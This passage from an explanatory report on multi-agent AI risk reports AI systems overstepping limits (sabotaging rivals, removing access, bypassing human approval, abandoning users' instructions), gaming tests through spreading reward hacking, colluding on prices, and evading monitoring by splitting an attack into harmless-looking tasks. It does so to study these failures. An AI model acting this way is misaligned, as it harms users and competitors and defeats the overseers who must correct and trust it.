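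In this model, combining safe systems can create danger only if some rule needs at least two abilities at once. If every new ability follows from a single existing one, anything the group can reach is something one member could reach alone, so testing the members is enough. Where there are rules that combine abilities, people can list the smallest dangerous combinations, and a group is safe exactly when its pooled abilities include none of them. Spera shows that compiling this list can take a very long time for large systems, although checking a group against a finished list is quick. Someone also has to know all the rules and all the forbidden results. That may be realistic for a bank's payment programs, but nobody has a full list of what a general-purpose model can do.

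Steps with more than one prerequisite are common in AI agents' ordinary work. For example, an agent might need both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using several tools and found that 42.6% included at least one such step. The figure doesn't measure how often these combinations of prerequisites are dangerous.

Criminals have already exploited a related weakness. As Anderson recounts, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then used other copies to carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the split-up tasks. Unlike the bank's programs, these copies all had the same abilities, but none could see the whole campaign. Seeing it might have led them to refuse.

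### Agents that would each accept the off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, gives one reason an AI agent might choose to be corrigible, or open to correction and shutdown. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either approve the action or switch the agent off. The action is worth $u$ to both of them, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows $u$ but the agent doesn't. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is at least as good as acting, because the person will block the action only when it would do harm.

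Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, consider a person who does make mistakes, mostly when the options are close in value. Suppose the agent's belief about $u$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how error-prone the person is. The agent will wait if

$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

If $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the agent waits when $\mu$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5, it is so confident in the action that it expects to lose more from a mistaken veto than from a harmful result, so it acts without asking. Below −0.5, it switches itself off.

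Now two agents each control one of a firm's advertising campaigns, and a single marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm gets $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Each agent thinks its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48. The agents choose at the same time and can't communicate. Each cell in the table lists the result agent 1 expects, then the result agent 2 expects.

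| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

With the other agent switched off, each agent would rather wait (0.49) than launch (0.48), so each is corrigible alone. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does better by launching (0.41) than by waiting (0.39). If agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). The only stable outcome without random choices is for both to launch without asking. Each agent expects the other's campaign to lose money, and waiting would let the manager run only that campaign.

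Corrigibility does compose if the campaigns have separate budgets and customers, so that running both is worth exactly $u_1 + u_2$. Agent 2's action then adds the same amount to each of agent 1's options, so it can't change which is best. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents. In other cases, one has to apply the rule for waiting to the difference an agent's own action makes. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's campaign changes the result by $0.4(u_1 - u_2)$. Agent 1 expects this change to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting is only 0.16.

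The agents' beliefs put them very close to the limit of 0.5, and some of the differences in the table are tiny, so the example proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is likely. Agrawal and colleagues report finding the same failure with many other ways of combining the two values. Communication might prevent it, since agents could agree to wait. An earlier study, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) by Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, found particular cases in which uncertainty was enough to keep several agents corrigible.

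### Checkers with the same blind spot

Checkers don't need to have identical blind spots to be much less useful than independent ones. Suppose five checkers each miss 10% of errors, which would let only one error in 100,000 past all five if their misses were independent. But suppose the checkers act as one a fifth of the time, either all catching an error or all missing it. Each checker still misses 10% of errors, but the chance that all five miss one is now

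$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1^5 \approx 0.02$$

That is one error in 50, or 2,000 times as many. Testing any single checker would not reveal the difference. Adding five more checkers would hardly help, because the shared misses alone let 2% of errors through.

Shared failures can also be harmless. In the earlier example of a job that passes through 100 programs, the chance of success would rise from 37% to 99% if all the programs failed on the same jobs. Shared failures are dangerous mainly where people rely on one system to make up for another's mistakes.

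*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an experiment on how often agents fail together. In each of its 18,000 trials, one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral language model, both failed in 90% of the trials where at least one did. If two agents each failed 10% of the time independently, that figure would be about 5%. Part of the overlap may come from the handoff, since a bad first step can spoil the second. But the link between the agents' failures weakened significantly when a different model took over one of the roles, so sharing a model also matters.

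Choosing a different model from another company brought no further improvement. Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different family of models than the agents they watch. This may still be sensible, but the experiment supports only the use of a different model. Narrow systems can also fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell and colleagues of conventional machine-learning programs that worked on network intrusions and hospital readmissions. Joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would be if errors were independent.

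Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices when there is no wrong answer. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another trial, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

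This similarity causes harm when the agents need the same resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A single agent doing this might have caused little trouble. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and developers.

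### Groups that ignore what their members know

Groups can also do badly because they fail to use information their members have. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts, and together these were enough to show that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and voted. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, while groups of the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

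People make the same mistake in similar experiments, because discussion tends to return to what everyone already knows. Making agents more trusting would not be a safe fix. Anthropic also tested agents that relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, though Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Agents need to be able to tell a colleague who has an unwelcome fact from one who is making things up.

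Agents may settle too early partly because they are drawn to the majority. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured this pull in groups of up to 1,000 agents, and *Science Advances* published the study in 2026. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then saw everybody's current choice and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing the first option was close to

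$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

Here $m$ is the share of agents who favour the first option minus the share who favour the second, and $\beta$ is now the strength of the pull towards the majority. Suppose 60% favour the first option, so $m = 0.2$. If $\beta = 2$, the next agent will choose it with probability 69%, and the majority tends to grow. If $\beta = 0.5$, the probability is 55%, and the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is $\beta = 1$, though a large group needs a stronger pull to agree completely.

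For most models, the pull towards the majority weakens as groups get larger, which limits how many agents can reach agreement. The limit was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pull was still strong enough for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. Agreement did no harm in this study because neither option was wrong, but the same pull would be harmful if most of the group started out wrong.

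Ethical concerns can get lost in a group much as facts do. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting projects based on cases that American regulators had brought against companies. In one, the agents had to plan how to raise a regional bank's profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were software projects: a news recommender whose most popular articles were often false, and a hospital system that could save money by leaving patients with sepsis untreated.

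The organisations and the single agents used the same model. In the consulting projects, the single agent was also told to imagine a discussion among the members of a consultancy, which gave it some of the benefit of different points of view. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal gave the organisations an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72. Single agents refused more of the work, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap in the automated ethics scores.

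The records of the work suggest why. Managers divided each project into parts, and an agent with a narrow part, such as the financial forecast, tended not to consider who might be harmed. When agents did object, their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news project, a reviewer approved a colleague's plan that spread as much misinformation as possible, although the reviewer had written a more balanced program itself.

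Better models may reduce the problem. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between organisations and single agents fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting projects, on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost disappeared in the sepsis project. In the news project, both behaved better, but the gap stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT models. So an organisation can be less ethical than a single agent using the same model, but it isn't always.

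### Conflict and copied cheating

The agents in those organisations had a common goal. Anthropic also gave three copies of a Claude model conflicting orders. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Over four hours, agents from every model tested came to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, disguised some of their actions and removed one another's access.

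Each model went through 120 trials. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting out the others or never ended. Trials with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually ended within two hours, though Mythos agents sometimes shut out their rivals before making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force more quickly.

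Even when agents settle a conflict peacefully, people could end up with less control. In several trials with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to keep whichever version ran fastest. One agent looked for a way of measuring speed that seemed neutral but favoured its own language, and the agents whose versions lost abandoned their users' instructions. Stopping to ask a person would have been safer, and some agents did.

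Misconduct can also spread by example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The rules told them to report an impossible task and forbade them to tailor their code to the tests. Most of the agents were copies of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a file of their teammates' earlier work. If the file contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% if the file contained only honest work.

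Even without an example to copy, a third of team members cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions stating that the system would accept any code that passed the tests. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who worked without it.

Catching a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. When a note in the file said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82% for one that had already been accepted.

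Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some agents cheated after seeing only honest colleagues fail, so cheating neighbours weren't the only influence. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

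The habit was also fairly easy to interrupt by handing the work to a fresh agent. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty file. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one good result doesn't show that a developer has solved the problem.

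### Whether this is more than one model's flaws

These experiments can be read as showing one model's flaws repeated many times, rather than anything that emerges from interaction. That reading is mostly right for the identical names and stories, because Anthropic could have found the same habit by running one agent 30 times and comparing the results. The flooded queue is only slightly different, because it takes many agents to cause the damage, although a single agent may have the same bad habit.

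*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) derives the agreement among 1,000 agents from a single agent's response curve, which gives the chance that one agent will adopt a majority view of a given strength. The calculation puts GPT-4 Turbo's limit at about 1,600 agents, which is consistent with the experiment. Since researchers can deduce the group's behaviour from that of a single agent, it isn't emergence in the strict sense. But measuring the curve requires showing the agent what a group has chosen, which tests of single agents rarely do.

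Vaid kept the model and the rules the same while changing the contents of the file, which answers part of the objection. A fixed tendency to cheat could not explain a rise from 4% to 94%. Still, much of the effect comes from how each agent reacts to apparent permission. In one comparison, all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the file presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. A developer could test a single agent for this weakness by giving it a file that shows an accepted cheat. It is harder to detect the spread through a network this way, because the spread also depends on which agents see whose work.

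The experiments that best answer the objection compare a group with one agent that uses the same model and has the whole problem. Anthropic's test with private facts and Shen and colleagues' experiments with organisations both do this. In both, one agent often did well where a group of its copies did badly, so the difference must come from how the group divided or shared the work. Anderson distinguishes between two effects that may occur in a group. Contact with others may make each agent behave worse, as in Vaid's experiments, or the group may behave worse than its members would alone. Shen and colleagues' organisations show mainly the second effect. Their forecasters did nothing wrong by forecasting, but too few agents were assigned to think about the whole plan.

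Interaction can also improve results. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) cites work in which pairs of models became more accurate by debating. A group can therefore behave better or worse than its members do individually, and developers have to test the group to find out which.

A mixed population would test the objection further, because its members would not all have the same flaws. Bhardwaj and colleagues took a step in that direction by substituting one model for another. Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that when AI agents from different developers compete for scarce resources such as charging slots, more intelligent agents can leave the whole population worse off.

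Nearly all of these experiments used copies of general-purpose models, which can do things that narrow programs can't. A credit model, for example, can't copy another model's cheating or invent a way to shut out a rival. But the bank's two payment programs can send money to a stranger without general intelligence, and narrow programs can also share blind spots.

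## Pricing and trading algorithms as a test case

Narrow programs run by rival firms have reacted to one another in real markets for years. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Trading programs buy and sell futures and shares faster than any person could. A program that sets petrol prices can't deceive its owner or copy itself to a rented server, so any harm such programs do together doesn't depend on general intelligence.

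Pricing programs seem to have raised prices for some customers for long periods, and trading programs were involved in a crash that disrupted American markets for about half an hour in 2010.

### When rivals can keep prices high

Suppose several shops sell the same product, and every customer buys from the cheapest. If they all charge more than the product costs them, any one of them can take all the customers by charging a penny less. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If the shops set prices only once, the price should end up close to cost, even with just two.

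Shops that meet day after day can do better by punishing price cuts. Let $\pi$ be the profit a monopolist would make in each round, and let $\delta$ be the shops' patience, meaning that £1 in the next round is worth £$\delta$ now. If all the shops charge the monopoly price, each earns $\pi/n$ a round. A shop that undercuts the others earns almost all of $\pi$ once, but then they respond by selling at cost for ever, and it earns nothing more. Undercutting doesn't pay if

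$$\frac{\pi/n}{1-\delta} \geq \pi, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad \delta \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The punishment can be temporary. If the shops go back to the high price after $T$ rounds of pricing at cost, undercutting still doesn't pay as long as $1 + \delta + \dots + \delta^T$ is at least $n$.

| Sellers | Patience needed if punishment lasts for ever | Rounds of punishment needed if $\delta = 0.95$ |
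|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 9 |

Real firms are usually patient enough. At an interest rate of 5% a year, $\delta$ is about 0.9999 for shops that change their prices daily, which would satisfy the condition for thousands of sellers. Reaching the high price without an agreement is harder. In early laboratory experiments that Calvano and colleagues cite, two people often did this without talking, but three rarely did and four almost never did, although later results were more mixed. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, partly because regulators have thought that people seldom reach high prices without one.

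### Programs that learn to punish

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs could learn by trial and error to keep prices high. Their two sellers offered similar but not identical products that each cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.9.

Each seller used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of scores. The table had a row for every pair of prices the sellers might have charged in the last round and a column for each of the 15 prices the program could charge next, or 3,375 scores in all. After each round, the program updated the score for the price it had just charged:

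$$\text{new score} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{old score} + \alpha\,(\text{profit} + \delta \times \text{best score in the next row})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the speed of learning, which was 0.15 in the main experiment, and $\delta$ was 0.95. If the old score was 6, the profit 0.3 and the best score in the next row 6.2, the new score would be about 6.03. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest score. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

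Over 1,000 sessions, the two sellers' profits ended up, on average, 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In the most common case, both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78. Whatever the size of the cut, the rival lowered its own price to about 1.54 in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The program that made the first cut lost 3% to 4% of its long-run profits in the brief price war, and more than 95% of such cuts lost money.

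Learning took an average of 850,000 rounds at middling settings, which is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices daily and about eight years for one that changes them every five minutes. Prices began to rise well before learning finished. Firms could also train their programs in advance, but much of that training would not carry over to new rivals. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with unfamiliar opponents, the 85% fell to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time.

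### Collusion or failed learning

Pricing programs can also set high prices because they haven't yet learned that a lower price would earn more. In 2008, the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak found that learning programs restricted their output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such programs can't use the threat of punishment to deter price cuts, so their high prices are probably a mistake.

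Calvano and colleagues make a good case that their programs were doing something different. When they reduced $\delta$ to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered much less, the extra profit fell from over 80% of the possible gain to 16%. It was also small for programs without memory. After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. This makes sense as a punishment but would be odd if prices were drifting back to where they had settled. In the main experiment, each program's strategy earned, on average, within about 0.2% of what the best possible reply to its rival's strategy would have earned.

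When $\delta$ fell below 0.35, the extra profit rose slightly, although the theory predicts a further fall. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because $\delta$ also affects how fast the programs learn.

Other programs often compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of seven standard learning methods, excluding Q-learning, in a market for identical goods. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. The clearest exception was UCB, which kept prices close to the maximum when it played against itself. UCB tracks only how much it has earned at each price, so it's hard to see how it could punish a rival, and the high prices look more like failed learning. Q-learning still reached more than 77% of the possible gain when Calvano and colleagues made the products identical.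 So learning programs can collude, but whether they do depends heavily on the method.

The distinction matters because a smarter competitor could exploit a program that overcharges by mistake, and its owner would probably replace it. Rivals have much less reason to undercut a program that punishes price cuts effectively. Hiding competitors' prices from the programs may not solve the problem. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* describes Q-learning programs that kept prices high even though they could see only their own past prices. They learned to punish themselves for price cuts. Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could demand a firm's program and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a human manager.

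### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of which stations used it, so they looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly and lastingly in ways that suggested software. Most of these changes came around the time the software became available.

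A station might buy software because its area is getting busier, in which case its profits could have risen without the software. To allow for this, Assad and colleagues used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a headquarters' decision is less likely to depend on conditions in one town.

Fuel stations with no local competitor didn't increase their margins after adopting the pricing software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. In their 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated the rise at 28% for two-station markets where both adopted it. If a station had been making 8 cents a litre, that would add about €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

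This pattern is hard to explain by software getting better at judging what drivers will pay, because that should also have helped stations without competitors. The pattern also means that someone who studied only one station's software could easily have missed the problem.

The study doesn't show what the programs had learned, or whether they punished price cuts. Rivals might also have bought their software from the same supplier, which could then coordinate their prices. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, discuss this possibility in a summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), and conclude more cautiously that adoption "may have softened competition".

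### Sellers built on language models

Language models can arrive at high prices without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in almost the same market as Calvano and colleagues' programs. Each copy saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and kept notes for its next decision. Its instructions told it to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating. Within 300 rounds, prices were well above the competitive level.

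A small change in the instructions had a large effect on profits. One version repeated that profit came first, and the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were high with both, but the first version brought profits close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues also went back to earlier rounds and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the seller's next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, so the aim of avoiding price wars was one cause of the high prices, though apparently not a large one. The main result also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

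The evidence of punishment is weaker here than for Q-learning. With the first instructions, if one seller's price was $1 lower, the other's next price was only about 10 cents lower on average. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs often responded to a 20-cent cut with a cut at least as large.

Prices also depend on how a firm sets up the model. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they received every past price and chose a new one each round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models instead received a summary of their results and chose, every 25 rounds, how often to charge each price. In some mixed markets, one seller held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed above cost. Regulators would so need to examine the whole setup, as well as the model and its instructions.

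*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two patient copies of a recent commercial model charged 57% more than the competitive price. Giving the sellers models of different sizes did little to prevent collusion, but patient sellers with a plain instruction to avoid it charged about 29% less than the competitive price. An honest firm might therefore be able to prevent collusion with a simple instruction, if it knew that it needed one. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it wouldn't.

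Anthropic tested larger groups in 2026. Three to eight Claude agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each agent's job was to maximise its own profit. When they had a private message channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Human managers who sent such messages could face prosecution.

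When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents matched prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it doesn't give the prices, and competing sellers of identical goods would also match if they had all cut their prices to cost. The similarity between copies can also break up cooperation. In another of Anthropic's games, the agents could all gain by cooperating, but they all betrayed one another at the same moment and lost much of their reward.

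Sellers can also collude by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language models running firms each specialised in different products without exchanging messages. It also reviews a study in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

Nobody has yet shown how much of this happens in real markets. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun using generative AI in pricing. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, in which markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could each firm getting better at setting its own prices. In 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

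### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can do damage in minutes, whereas higher petrol margins build up over months. The official account of the Flash Crash is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), produced by the CFTC, the American futures regulator, with the SEC, which regulates share trading. Traders were already nervous that day, and there were fewer buyers than usual. Share indices, already down about 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast.

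Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the report's sequence of events, here in New York time:

- **2:32 pm.** A mutual fund group started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its investments against a fall in share prices. The E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The group used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
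- **2:32 to 2:45 pm.** The program sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, bought some of them. Other traders bought the futures and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.
- **2:45:28 pm.** Offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds.
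- **2:45:33 pm.** Trading resumed, prices steadied, and the E-mini soon began to recover.
- **2:40 to 3:00 pm.** In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from where they had been at 2:40.
- **3:08 pm.** The E-mini was almost back to its level before the fall.

The 9% rule could create a feedback loop, because the trading volume it used included resales of contracts the program had already sold. Suppose each contract it sold changed hands $r$ times within a minute. That would add $r$ to the minute's volume and lead the program to sell $0.09r$ more contracts in the next. If $r$ were 5, total sales would eventually reach 1.8 times the initial sale. If $r$ were 10, they would reach 10 times the initial sale, and above about 11 the selling would keep growing until the fund had nothing left to sell. These values of $r$ are illustrative, but they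 show how the program could respond to heavy trading as if it were strong demand, even if the same contracts were just passing between traders.

The high-frequency traders couldn't hold much of what the fund was selling. Kirilenko and colleagues found that they and the other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts combined. On the day of the crash, the high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days, when nothing had gone wrong, so testing their programs the day before would probably not have predicted the crash.

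The five-second halt worked partly because the E-mini trades on only one exchange. Traders could still place orders during the halt, and the exchange restarted trading with an auction. Pausing trading in individual shares worked less well. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, Accenture shares traded at one cent within two minutes, while the E-mini was already rising.

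People still disagree about how much the fund's order mattered. In its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010), CME Group objected that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading, and less than 9% of trading while the fund was selling. The fund also sold more than half its contracts after the halt, as prices recovered, so its order can't explain the crash without the shortage of buyers. The market data firm Nanex argued that the fund had only placed orders that waited for a buyer, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half were orders to sell immediately at the best available price. They also suggested that the usual link between the prices of futures and shares might have broken down.

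There was also deliberate misconduct. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. They said he had done this with large E-mini orders, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. How much his orders contributed to the crash is also disputed, but the official account explains the fall without assuming that anyone wanted a crash.

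### Why the damage stayed limited

Both cases involved losses, some of them permanent. Petrol stations can lower their prices again, but drivers don't get back what they overpaid. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled trades more than 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor who had sold at 55% below it was left with the loss.

The petrol software could only set prices, and above a certain price even a monopolist loses money because people drive less. A competitor that doesn't join in raising prices can also keep them down, as the German stations without the software seem to have done. New competitors can also help. When Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave the market at random, the programs' share of the possible extra profit fell below 60%.

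The Flash Crash was reversible largely because the companies whose shares fell were as productive after the crash as before it. Buyers had reason to return once they had time to look at the prices, which the halt gave them. In Perrow's terms, the halt briefly loosened the market's tight coupling. Timing may also have helped. If the fall had begun ten minutes before the stock market closed, the low prices could have lasted overnight, and lenders might have forced some investors to sell the next morning.

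These conditions wouldn't protect people in every market. If a town runs out of bread, its residents' hunger can't be undone afterwards, and no single exchange can pause every pricing, delivery and credit program involved. Competitors that don't use pricing software will also provide less protection as more of them adopt it. General-purpose models could make this worse, because they can reach high prices within a few hundred rounds and, if they can message each other, can agree on a minimum price.

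## Can a group of AI agents come to act as one?

The programs that raised petrol prices and deepened the Flash Crash had no common plan. The Claude agents that agreed minimum prices had one, but it covered only what to charge for some goods. Suppose a much larger group settled on its own aim and kept working towards it as members came and went. People would then face something close to the single powerful agent that worries Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, even if each member were fairly ordinary and easy to switch off.

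Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in early 2025 of a group of AI agents coming to act as one. The best candidate since then is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part.

### What a group needs to be an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count something as an agent if it has some representation of how things are, has goals for how things should be, and acts on that representation to achieve those goals. One of their examples is a small robot that looks for fallen cylinders and sets them upright. An agent must also be reasonably rational, so its beliefs should respond to evidence and not contradict one another. It doesn't have to be conscious, which is why a company can qualify.

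A group agent keeps its beliefs and goals from one task to the next, so acting together is not enough to make a group an agent. Strangers on a beach may form a human chain to save a swimmer. Each wants the rescue to succeed and does a part of it because the others are doing theirs, and they all know this about each other. But they are not a group agent, because they disband after the rescue.

Staying consistent is harder for a group than for a person. Suppose a charity will pay for a village well only if the water is safe and the charity can afford the work. Its three trustees vote on each question.

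| | Is the water safe? | Can we afford it? | Should we pay for the well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

No trustee has made a mistake, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it treats all members alike and settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. The charity could let one trustee decide everything, which is quick and usually consistent. It could also vote only on the two conditions and accept whatever follows from them, but it would then build a well that two of its three trustees oppose. A group can therefore hold a view that most of its members reject.

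### Whether AI systems would check one another

Yudkowsky and Soares expect very advanced AI systems to cooperate at people's expense, even if the systems want different things. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals and argues that they would naturally make a deal that leaves humanity out. A deal would avoid the waste of fighting. If two systems had equal chances of winning 100 units of resources in a conflict that destroyed 20 of them, each could expect 40 from fighting and 50 from a peaceful split. Each would need to know that the other would keep its word, and Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could work this out by reasoning about one another's code. People couldn't do the same, so they would have no reliable way to join the deal.

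Drexler takes the opposite view in *Reframing Superintelligence*, arguing that people can choose conditions in which collusion is fragile, however intelligent the systems are. They can give the systems different training and knowledge, limit what the systems can tell one another, and reward each one for exposing faults in the others' work. A conspiracy may then fail as soon as one member reports it. Suppose 10 AI reviewers each have a 20% chance of reporting a dangerous plan. All 10 will stay silent about 11% of the time if they choose independently, but 80% of the time if they are copies that always make the same choice.

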